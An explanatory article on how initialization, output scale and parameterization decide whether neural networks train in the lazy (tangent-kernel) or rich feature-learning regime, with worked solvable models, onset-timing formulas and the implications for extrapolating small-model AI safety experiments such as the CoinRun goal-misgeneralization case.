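# How initialization and parameterization decide when neural networks learn features, and what this means for AI safety experiments

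## What feature learning is and why a small safety experiment depends on it

Feature learning is the change training makes to a neural network's internal representation of its inputs. Training can bring the error on the training data close to zero while leaving this representation almost exactly as the random starting weights set it, but with different settings the same network, trained on the same data, builds new internal quantities suited to the task. The size of the starting weights, the scale of the output and the learning rate largely determine which of these happens, and settings that produce feature learning in a small network can fail to produce it in a large one. Anyone who trains small models to learn about the safety of large ones therefore has to know whether their models are learning features.

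### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and (except at the end) passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function. The lists of numbers between input and output are the hidden activations. Their length is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. A network with one hidden layer of width $n$ and a single output computes

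$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, $u_i$ holds the weights leading into hidden unit $i$, and $v_i$ is the weight leading out of it.

Training starts from random weights, drawn according to a rule called the initialization. Each of the many training steps that follow runs some examples through the network, uses a loss function to measure how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

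A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its hidden activations. If some weighted sum of hidden units goes up when there is a coin on the screen and down when there isn't, then "coin on the screen" is a feature of that network. This definition is loose, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by fourteen theorists, lists the formal definition of a feature as an open problem. The survey does report agreement that feature *learning* requires, at minimum, that the hidden activations on a given input move away from their initial values. The usual working definition adds that they must move by an amount that matters for the output. This added condition needs care because, in a very wide network, movements too small to notice in any one unit can add up to a large change in the output without giving the network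 a new feature.

### The tangent kernel, and the lazy and rich regimes

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\theta_0$ for their initial values. As long as the weights have not moved far, a first-order expansion describes the network:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ has one entry per weight and depends on the input and the random initial weights, but not on training. So the right-hand side is a linear model with adjustable coefficients on fixed (if complicated) functions of $x$.

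Now take a single training step on one example $x'$ with correct answer $y'$ and learning rate $\eta$. The weights move by $-\eta\,\mathcal{L}'(f(x'),y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$, where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Putting this movement into the expansion gives the change in the output on any other input $x$:

$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\,K(x,x')\,\mathcal{L}'(f(x'),y'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

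$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step that corrects the network's output on one input also changes its output on another. If $K$ is large for two photographs of dogs and small for a dog and a truck, then a step that corrects the answer on the first dog also shifts the answer on the second but barely changes the answer on the truck.

Since the tangent kernel $K$ depends on the weights, it generally changes as they do. In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, $K$ stays almost constant throughout training, and the network behaves like the linear model above. In the rich regime, $K$ and the hidden features both change substantially. Richness is the degree to which training departs from the lazy regime. A lazy network's starting weights determine how it will generalize from a given dataset, because they fix $K$ before the network has seen an example.

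The tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) uses a three-layer linear network to explain why a constant kernel goes with features that don't move. It estimates the first term that the linear expansion leaves out. This term is of order $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2/n$, where $\Delta h$ is the change in the hidden activations over a step, while the term kept is of order one. If each activation is also of order one, then $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is about $n$, so the neglected term is about the square of the *relative* change in the activations. A one percent change therefore leaves an error of roughly one part in ten thousand, but the linear description is useless when the activations change by their whole size. The argument is nonrigorous and concerns behaviour near initialization, but it agrees with the theorems.

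A network can fit its data even though its features hardly change during training, which may still seem odd. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) illustrates the arithmetic with a one-hidden-layer network. All the weights start at order one, and a constant multiplying the sum over hidden units keeps the output under control.

If the output sum is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the learning rate does not depend on the width $n$, the gradient for each hidden unit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so one step changes each activation by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The output adds up $n$ of these changes, each multiplied by $1/\sqrt{n}$. They do not cancel, because gradient descent moves every unit in the direction that reduces the loss, so the output changes by about $n\times 1/\sqrt{n}\times 1/\sqrt{n}=1$ at any width, while each activation changes by about ten percent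 at width 100 and one percent at width 10,000.

With a constant of $1/n$ and a learning rate proportional to $n$, each activation moves by order one at any width, and the output again moves by $n\times 1/n\times 1=1$. The size of the output's changes alone therefore does not distinguish the two networks.

The hidden layers of the two kinds of network differ visibly. Yang and Hu computed the infinite-width kernel and feature-learning limits for Word2Vec, an early method for turning words into vectors. The vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random in the kernel limit, but separated into cities and states in the feature-learning limit. The hidden layer of a very lazy network is, to a good approximation, still its random initialization, so that is what a researcher would be searching when looking there for a dangerous concept.

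### The same code at a larger width

A parameterization is a rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change as the network grows. Yang, Simon and Bernstein, in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), call it "just a recipe" for scaling these quantities as powers of width. The choice of recipe matters only when the width changes, for example when someone edits `width = 256` to `width = 4096`, because any one set of values at a single width fits many recipes.

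Widening a layer also changes its starting weights, because the software library's default initialization shrinks them to suit the larger layer. The learning rate stays the same. This is the standard parameterization, in which the initial weight variance is one over fan-in (the number of inputs to a unit) and all layers share one learning rate. Yang and Hu proved that under this rule, as the width $n$ grows, the outputs eventually blow up if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, and the network enters the lazy regime if it shrinks like $1/n$. Keeping the library's defaults therefore means choosing a parameterization that works badly in the infinite-width limit.

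Karkada trained a convolutional image network with PyTorch's defaults. Training diverged at large width, as predicted for the infinite-width limit, but only after he raised the learning rate to ten times that of his other experiments. At ordinary widths and learning rates, training was stable.

The loss function also affects whether wide networks learn features. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why networks that practitioners train with the standard parameterization plainly do learn features. When practitioners retune the learning rate at each size, the best value often falls more like $1/\sqrt{n}$ than $1/n$. With squared error, such a large learning rate should make training unstable, because the error signal grows with the output and feeds back into the weights. With cross-entropy,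 the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the outputs pass through a function that turns them into probabilities, which caps the error signal however large the outputs get. Haas and colleagues proved that the outputs can then diverge while the loss, gradients and hidden activations stay stable, and that at a $1/\sqrt{n}$ learning rate the hidden layers keep learning features at any width. This substantially qualifies the earlier conclusion about the standard parameterization. It also means that two size ladders (series of models of increasing size, trained by one fixed recipe) may behave differently because one uses squared error and the other cross-entropy.

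### How the idea developed

Initialization rules began as a way to keep signals stable. A hidden unit that adds up $n$ terms of random sign gets a total of about $\sqrt{n}$, so weights of variance $1/n$ keep it at order one. Simon and colleagues trace this rule to LeCun and co-authors in 1998. The rule concerns the network before training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyzed training itself and proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel converges to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. They also remarked that each individual activation moves less as width grows, but the collective movement remains significant, so the lower layers still contribute to the fit. This result gave theorists an exact account of training for a deep nonlinear network in the infinite-width limit, and raised the possibility that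 large networks work well because they are effectively kernel methods.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018, expanded 2019) that the cause was scale rather than width itself. If the output of almost any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the data, so the model trains lazily at any size. Doing this to a widened image classifier cut its test accuracy from 89.7 to 61.7 percent. They accepted that networks with standard initialization become lazy as all their layers widen, but argued that useful networks are far from that limit. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018), and several other groups studied the mean-field limit, which puts $1/n$ in front of the sum and in which hidden units keep moving however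 many there are. Yang and Hu extended this to deep networks with the maximal update parameterization, or muP, under which every layer keeps learning features at any width. They also proved that, within a broad family of scaling rules, every rule under which training neither blows up nor stalls gives either feature learning or a kernel method at infinite width, but never both. At finite width the transition is gradual, and real networks fall somewhere along it.

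### The wrong feature

A network that learns features may learn one that its designers did not want. In the standard example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin.

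A misgeneralizing feature predicts the right answer in training but the wrong behaviour outside it. Here the feature is something like "which way is right". The agent's behaviour in training is not enough to identify it, because an agent drawn to the tall wall at the end of each level would have behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". Success rates can also make an agent seem more drawn to coins than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a retrained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline that cycled at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent.

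The problem is easy to fix once somebody knows about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the original failure and then removed it by spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level. The problem is harder to fix when nobody has thought of the alternative feature, so the training data never separate it from the intended one.

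Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape. They conclude that misgeneralization depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning whatever inclines them towards one solution when the data permit several. Initialization, output scale and learning rate help determine these biases. In a lazy network the biases come from the initial tangent kernel, whereas in a rich network they also depend on which features grow during training and how fast.

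### From the small model to the large one

A safety researcher who trains a small model and sees a bad behaviour, or fails to see it, needs to know whether a large model would learn the same features, and at the same point in training.

A negative result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the network was in the lazy or the feature-learning regime. The bad feature may be absent because nothing in the task encourages it, because the network trained in the lazy regime and learned no features, or because the researcher stopped training before the feature's onset, the point at which it begins to grow quickly. Training loss may look healthy in all three cases.

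Testing larger models does not settle the question unless the recipe holds richness constant. Karkada points out that some published experiments varied the width but kept a rescaling constant fixed, which unintentionally changed the richness. In the one-hidden-layer example, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in front of the sum, the activations move ten times less at width 10,000 than at width 100. A behaviour that depends on learning a new feature would therefore tend to fade as the models grew. The researcher might report that scale removes the behaviour, when a different parameterization would have preserved it at every size.

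Extrapolation from small models rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a grid approximates a continuous fluid. They say that nobody has made it precise or proved it. The best practical support comes from tuning. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes a developer who tunes a small model and rescales the settings for a large one. Rescaling by the software's defaults does not reliably give a better model, while muP and its extensions generally do. This is decent evidence that learning rates and losses carry over between sizes when the parameterization is right, but much weaker evidence about which features the models have formed, because an agent that follows the coin and an agent that runs to the right can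 earn the same reward on every training level.

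## Calculating when a feature appears in networks simple enough to solve

A network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, can be solved by hand, and even in this network the time at which the single feature appears depends on the initial weights. The input is a single number $x$, the hidden activation is $ax$, and the output is $abx$. The strength of the feature is $u=ab$. The correct output is $sx$, so training has to bring $u$ from a small starting value $u_0$ up to the target $s$. If $x^2$ averages one, the squared-error loss is $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$.

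### The onset formula

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. It moves the two weights according to

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-u),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-u),$$

and the product rule then gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u).$$

The factor $a^2+b^2$ is this network's tangent kernel (leaving out the inputs), so the feature grows at a speed equal to the kernel times the remaining error. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, $a^2+b^2$ is just $2u$, and

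$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes population growth. When $u$ is tiny, it changes slowly, however large the error. At $a=b=0$ the gradient is zero, so the weights don't move, even though the loss is far from its minimum. This point is a saddle, and a network with small initial weights starts near it.

The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half the target at

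$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(s/u_0-1)}{2s}.$$

For $s=1$ this gives times of 2.3 when $u_0=0.01$, 4.6 when $u_0=0.0001$ and 6.9 when $u_0=0.000001$. At a learning rate of 0.01, those are 230, 460 and 690 steps. Cutting both weights tenfold cuts $u_0$ a hundredfold but adds only a fixed $2.3/s$ to the delay. The tangent kernel grows from $2u_0$ to $2s$ during training. That is a factor of 100 when $u_0=0.01$ and more in the other two cases, so all three are firmly in the rich regime.

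Now add a second, weaker feature with its own pair of weights and a target of $s=0.5$.

| Initial strength $u_0$ | Half-time, $s=1$ | Half-time, $s=0.5$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 6.2 |

Smaller initial weights delay both features and widen the gap between them, but each feature still takes $2.2/s$ to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its target. At $u_0=0.01$ the two rises overlap, and the loss falls in what looks like one smooth curve. At $u_0=0.000001$ the strong feature is 90 percent complete at time 8.0 and the weak one does not reach 10 percent until 10.9, so the loss has a flat stretch in between. Someone who stopped training at time 9 would find only the strong feature and might conclude that the network would not learn the weak one.

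### The staircase

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in 2014 that a linear network, which is a product of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, can behave like a collection of these two-weight models. Levine (2026) sets out the result in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The inputs must be whitened, which means transformed so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The singular value decomposition then splits the correlation between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$ called its singular value. If the initial weights line up with these patterns and the two layers start in balance, each pattern follows the logistic equation above, independently of the rest. The network learns the patterns from strongest to weakest, and when the onsets are far enough apart, the training error has a long plateau before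 each drop.

Clean steps are hard to get when the strengths are similar. With $s=1$ and $s=0.95$, the formula requires a $u_0$ of about $10^{-38}$ for the first pattern to be 90 percent complete before the second reaches 10 percent. Levine's own illustration, with four strengths between 1 and 0.85, produces four clean steps by using initial values chosen separately for each pattern. Many overlapping onsets also produce a smooth loss curve, so a smooth curve is weak evidence against feature learning.

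The network still changes during a plateau. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what a single gradient step does to a very wide linear network in a mean-field scaling. In every layer, the step adds a single new component to the similarities between the hidden activations for each pair of training inputs, and that component already reflects the correct outputs. Its size in layer $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, which is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers, so the deeper layers change more. They also proved that when the inputs have no preferred direction, the one-step features never do better on new data than a well-tuned linear regression on the original features.

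### When the two weights start out unequal

Balance was an assumption, and dropping it changes the outcome a good deal. From the equations for $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2)=2ab(s-u)-2ab(s-u)=0,$$

so the imbalance $d=a^2-b^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2=(a^2-b^2)^2+4a^2b^2$, the speed of learning becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{d^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

With $a=\sqrt{10}$ and $b=0$, the feature strength $u$ starts at zero, but the initialization is not small because the imbalance $d$ is 10. For a feature with $s=1$, the tangent kernel grows by only 2% during training, from 10 to 10.2. The strength follows $u\approx s(1-e^{-10t})$, with no plateau, and reaches half its target at about $t=0.07$. The weaker feature, with $s=0.5$, reaches half its target at about the same time because the rate no longer depends on $s$. The large imbalance therefore removes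 both the initial delay and the order in which the features appear.

If instead $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, then $d$ is only 0.01, and the half-time for $s=1$ is about 3.0, similar to the balanced case. The regime in this model depends on the size of $d$ compared with $2s$, so it can't be inferred from the output starting at zero.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the matrix version exactly for two-layer linear networks. It defines the imbalance $\lambda$ by $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\lambda I$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the first and second weight matrices. The solution assumes whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. When the initial weights also line up with the task, each singular value approaches the S-shaped curve as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the curve $1-e^{-|\lambda| t}$ as $|\lambda|$ grows large, just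 as in the two-weight model. The paper also proves that wide networks with the usual one-over-fan-in weights come close to satisfying the equation that defines $\lambda$.

Their solution also shows that one layer can change substantially in a network that counts as "lazy" because its tangent kernel barely changes. In the example with $a=\sqrt{10}$, the large weight changes by half a percent while the small one goes from 0 to 0.31, but the small weight contributes almost nothing to the kernel. Dominé and colleagues found that with weight matrices, too, the layer with small weights takes on the task's structure and the layer with large weights doesn't, even though the tangent kernel is nearly constant. If the first layer is the small one, its activations carry learned features, and a researcher who measured only the kernel would miss them.

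*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar conserved quantity for each hidden unit and allows each layer its own learning rate. The conserved quantity includes these rates, so raising one layer's rate shifts the balance between layers just as larger weights would. The paper shows that when the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a linear network becomes lazy if all its hidden units have a large imbalance of the same sign, and rich as the imbalances go to zero.

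Narrower networks can show what both groups call a delayed rich regime. The simplest case is one hidden unit with many inputs, $f(x)=a\,w^\top x$, whose input weights $w$ start large and whose output weight $a$ starts small. Training first adjusts $a$, which fits as much of the task as the initial direction of $w$ allows. Only afterwards, $w$ turns towards the right direction, at a rate inversely proportional to the imbalance. For an imbalance of 10, a target of length one and an initial $w$ at 60 degrees to it, the equations of Kunin and colleagues predict that the loss falls by a quarter within a few tenths of a time unit. The cosine of the angle then takes about 13 more units to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Anyone who checked during the first few units would classify this network as lazy.

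When the hidden units are nonlinear, the sign of the imbalance has a different effect, and a relatively large output layer can speed up feature learning.

### Two solutions to the same data

So far the data had one solution and the initial weights decided only when the network got there. When the data leave several solutions open, the initial weights also help to choose among them. The standard model is the diagonal linear network, in which every input coordinate has its own pair of weights:

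$$f(x)=\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\qquad \beta_i=a_ib_i.$$

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the scale of the initial weights moves such a network between two kinds of solution. Large initial weights lead to the solution with the smallest L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum\beta_i^2}$, which spreads its magnitude over many coefficients. Very small initial weights lead to the solution with the smallest L1 norm, $\sum|\beta_i|$, which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients at zero.

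Two coordinates and one training example are enough to see it happen. Let the input be $(1,2)$ and the correct output 2, so that any $\beta$ with $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$ fits perfectly. Start each pair at $a_i=\sqrt d$ and $b_i=0$. The imbalance equation now reads

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt}=\sqrt{d^2+4\beta_i^2}\;\,x_i\,r(t),$$

where $r(t)$ is the remaining error on the example. Dividing by the square root and integrating gives

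$$\beta_i=\tfrac d2\,\sinh(2x_iR),$$

with $R$ the error accumulated over training, which is the same number for both coordinates. Requiring a perfect fit then fixes $R$.

| Initial weight $a_i=\sqrt d$ | Solution $(\beta_1,\beta_2)$ | Output on the new input $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.34, 0.83) | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | (0.05, 0.98) | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | (0.005, 0.998) | 0.005 |

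The first row matches the L2 solution to two decimals because $\sinh z\approx z$ for small $z$, which makes the coefficients proportional to the inputs. The last row is nearly the L1 solution, $(0,1)$. All four networks have zero training error.

The solution is sparse because the second coefficient becomes large before the first does. Near the start, each coefficient grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its input, and the second grows at twice the rate of the first. When the second has grown enough to fit the example, the first has reached only $\sqrt d/2$, and it stops growing because no error remains. The second grows faster only because its input is numerically larger. Measuring that input in a unit twice as large would make the two rates equal, so the network won't necessarily keep the coordinate its designers intended.

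Scale is not the only setting that decides between the two solutions. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) treats a version in which each coefficient is the difference of two products, so that large balanced weights can cancel and still give zero output. The quantity that controls the transition there is

$$4\alpha\,\frac{1+\sigma^2}{1-\sigma^2},$$

where the scale $\alpha$ is the product of the two weights in a pair and the shape $\sigma$ is the difference of their sizes divided by the sum. At $\sigma=0.9$ the fraction is 9.5, so a lopsided network behaves like a balanced one whose $\alpha$ is almost ten times larger.

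According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), multiplying the width by $k$ in the model of Woodworth and colleagues has the same effect as multiplying the initial weights by $\sqrt k$. Increasing the width from 256 to 4096 without shrinking the initial weights would therefore act like making them four times larger. The same paper finds that with a classification loss, the error signal never quite reaches zero, and a network trained for an unlimited time ends up with the rich solution however large its initial weights were. The solution a classifier reaches therefore depends on when training stops.

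### Timing in nonlinear networks

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the timing calculation to two-layer networks whose hidden units may be nonlinear. Each hidden unit starts dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. A dormant unit turns towards the direction that maximizes its utility, which is the correlation between its output and the remaining error, and its utility determines how fast it grows. The first unit to reach size one becomes active. The active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling, and the dormant units grow in response to the error that is left. This two-step approximation to training is called alternating gradient flows.

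If a unit finds its best direction quickly and has utility $U$ when its weights are scaled to length one, it becomes active after roughly

$$t\approx\frac{c}{\kappa U},\qquad c=\begin{cases}\ln(1/\lVert\theta_0\rVert) & \kappa=2,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\lVert\theta_0\rVert^{2-\kappa}-1}{\kappa-2} & \kappa>2,\end{cases}$$

where $\lVert\theta_0\rVert$ is the initial size of its weights. The exponent $\kappa$ counts how many small weights multiply together in the unit's output. For the two-weight model $\kappa=2$ and $U=s/2$, and the formula gives 6.6 for $s=1$ and $u_0=0.000001$, against the exact half-time of 6.9.

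The exponent $\kappa$ strongly affects how long a feature takes to appear. It is 2 for a unit with a linear activation or with ReLU, the common activation that sets negative values to zero. It is 3 for a unit that squares its input and for a simplified attention head, the component language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. Reducing $\lVert\theta_0\rVert$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises $c$ from 4.6 to 6.9 when $\kappa=2$, but from 99 to 999 when $\kappa=3$. The feature then takes about 1.5 times as many steps to appear in the first case and about ten times as many in the second, where a training run of fixed length could easily end too early.

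Kunin and colleagues applied the method to modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by some $p$. Networks trained on this task are known to represent numbers as waves of particular frequencies. With squaring units, the theory predicts that the network learns frequencies from strongest to weakest in the encoding of the numbers. In a test with $p=20$ and an encoding built from three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order. The lower bound on the wait for each frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the bound at least eight times as long for dormant units of the same size.

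In the more common version of the task, each number has its own input unit, which makes all frequencies equally strong. The random initial weights then determine the order in which the network learns them. This fits Levine's remark that the representations such networks use vary from one random seed to the next. It is also a reason to run several seeds before reporting which feature a small model forms.

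Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, traced this difference to two mechanisms. In linear networks, features appear at different times because stronger patterns in the data grow faster in all units at once. In networks with squaring units or simplified attention, the timing depends on the initial weights, because larger weights grow at a faster relative rate. In the simplest example, $dv/dt=v^2$, when a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1, a unit that starts at 0.009 is still at 0.08.

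Their simulations agree with this. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in attention models. Adding hidden units to a linear network hardly changed its loss curve, whereas adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest few random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them. Timing can therefore change with model size simply because larger models have more heads, even if each head's initial weights come from the same distribution.

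The proofs cover much less than the simulations. Kunin and colleagues' proof that alternating gradient flows agree with real training covers only diagonal linear networks, as the initial weights go to zero. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, they offer a conjecture with numerical support. Both groups' timing results assume two layers, squared error, small initial weights and tiny steps on the full dataset. The activation function matters even within those limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that networks with the S-shaped tanh function start out like linear ones, with all units growing along one direction, but probably do not then move from saddle to saddle in general.

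Results for other nonlinear networks are partial. Levine describes a theorem of Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few inputs. Training again proceeds in stages, and the wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) analyzed how deep ReLU networks with small initial weights escape the first saddle. They proved that along the best escape route, one direction dominates the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$, a bound that is only 2 at layer 16. Simon and colleagues conclude that no unified framework yet exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. For the deep networks used in most safety experiments, researchers can use the solvable models to predict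 the direction of these effects, but have to measure when a feature appears.

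## Choosing the size of the initial weights and of the output

The most direct way to control richness is to put a constant in front of the network's output. Chizat and colleagues replaced a network $f(w)$, with weights $w$ and initial weights $w_0$, by

$$F(w)=\alpha\,[f(w)-f(w_0)],$$

where $\alpha$ is the output scale. They also divided the loss by $\alpha^2$, which in plain gradient descent amounts to dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. The square is there because the scale acts twice. It makes the gradient $\alpha$ times larger, and it makes any given movement of the weights change the output $\alpha$ times as much. Without the correction, a step at $\alpha=100$ would move the output 10,000 times as far as a step at $\alpha=1$.

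### Three scales in the two-weight network

If both weights in the earlier two-weight network $f=ab$ start at 1 and the correct value of $F$ is 1, training has to bring $ab$ from 1 to $1+1/\alpha$. The weights stay equal, so each ends at $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$.

| Output scale $\alpha$ | Final value of each weight | Growth of the tangent kernel | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.01 times | 0.0001 |
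| 1 | 1.41 | 2 times | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 101 times | 99 |

Each weight moves by 0.5% at scale 100 and by 41% at scale 1, and grows about tenfold at scale 0.01. All three networks end with the same output and zero error.

Subtracting the initial output, known as centring, matters most at large scales. Without it, the network with $\alpha=100$ would start with an output of 100, and training would have to shrink $ab$ from 1 to 0.01. Each weight would shrink by 90%, a large movement despite the large scale. At $\alpha=0.01$, leaving out centring would only change the final weights from 10.05 to 10. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019). Centring made no difference at scales of order one or below, but at large scales training did not converge without it.

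There are two common ways to centre a network. One is to subtract the output of a frozen copy of the initial network from that of the trained one. The copy remains part of the model, so it is also needed at test time. The other is to create the hidden units in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights, so that the initial output is exactly zero.

Chizat and colleagues also give a quantity that predicts laziness before training starts. For squared error and a correct output $y$ it is

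$$\kappa=\lVert F(w_0)-y\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2F(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert DF(w_0)\rVert^2},$$

where $DF$ and $D^2F$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The first derivative measures how strongly the output responds to the weights, and the second how quickly that response changes as they move. In the two-weight example $\kappa=1/(2\alpha)$, or 0.005 at scale 100, which is the fraction by which each weight moved. A small $\kappa$ guarantees lazy training, but a large one does not guarantee rich training.

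The formula also shows that an output scale is large or small only relative to the size of the target. Each weight in the two-weight network changes by 41% both when $\alpha=1$ and the target is 1 and when $\alpha=100$ and the target is 100.

A single network can therefore be rich for one feature and nearly lazy for another. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves a very wide two-layer linear network that learns many patterns of different strengths. Suppose all initial weights have variance one and the output scale is one third, in units where a scale of one keeps features moving at any width. By the paper's formula, learning a pattern of strength 1 contributes 2.2 times as much to the hidden layer's variance as initialization does. Learning a pattern of strength 0.1 contributes only 4% as much as initialization, although the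 network's output ends up correct on both patterns. Someone searching the hidden layer for the weak pattern could easily miss it.

### Initial weights as a control

Making the initial weights larger has much the same effect as raising the output scale. In a network of $q$ layers with ReLU units and no additive constants (biases), multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$. Chizat and colleagues point out that multiplying the initial weights by $\lambda$ is therefore equivalent to multiplying the output scale by $\lambda^q$, apart from a change in the learning rate. In the two-weight network, initial weights of 10 give the same 0.5% movement as an output scale of 100.

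An output multiplier avoids two problems with using the initial weights to set the effective output scale. The weights are a coarse control in deep networks, since doubling them across ten layers raises that scale about a thousandfold. Scaling the weights also stops being equivalent to scaling the output when the network contains normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size and so cancel the scale of the weights just before them.

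The effect is easy to see when the right features are known. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate a "teacher" network of three, on two-dimensional inputs, with $\alpha/n$ in front of the sum over the $n$ hidden units. At $\alpha=0.1$, the 200 weight vectors grew substantially and gathered around the teacher's three directions. At $\alpha=30$, they hardly moved, even though the loss fell. This reproduces a demonstration by Chizat and colleagues, who varied the size of the initial weights in a network of 20 units. In Chizat and colleagues' larger version, with 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized network.

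### The crossover moves with width

An output scale $\alpha$ that gives rich training at one width can give lazy training at another. Geiger and colleagues studied this under the NTK parameterization, in which all weights start at order one and each hidden layer's sum is multiplied by $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort 10,000 images of clothes into two groups, at many widths and over eleven orders of magnitude in $\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ at which training switched between lazy and rich fell as $1/\sqrt n$. When they plotted the change in the tangent kernel against $\alpha\sqrt n$ instead of $\alpha$, the curves for different widths coincided.

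They explain the boundary by comparing how fast the network fits the data with how fast its hidden activations change. When the loss is divided by $\alpha^2$, the time a lazy network takes to fit the data doesn't depend on width or scale, so it can serve as the unit of time. Each hidden activation changes at a rate of about $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. If $\alpha\sqrt n$ is 100, the activations have changed by about a hundredth when training ends. If it is 0.01, they change by their whole size within a hundredth of a unit. The output is still far too small to fit the data at that point, so the weights have to keep growing. The boundary therefore lies where $\alpha\sqrt n$ is around one. This argument is heuristic, but it matches the measurements.

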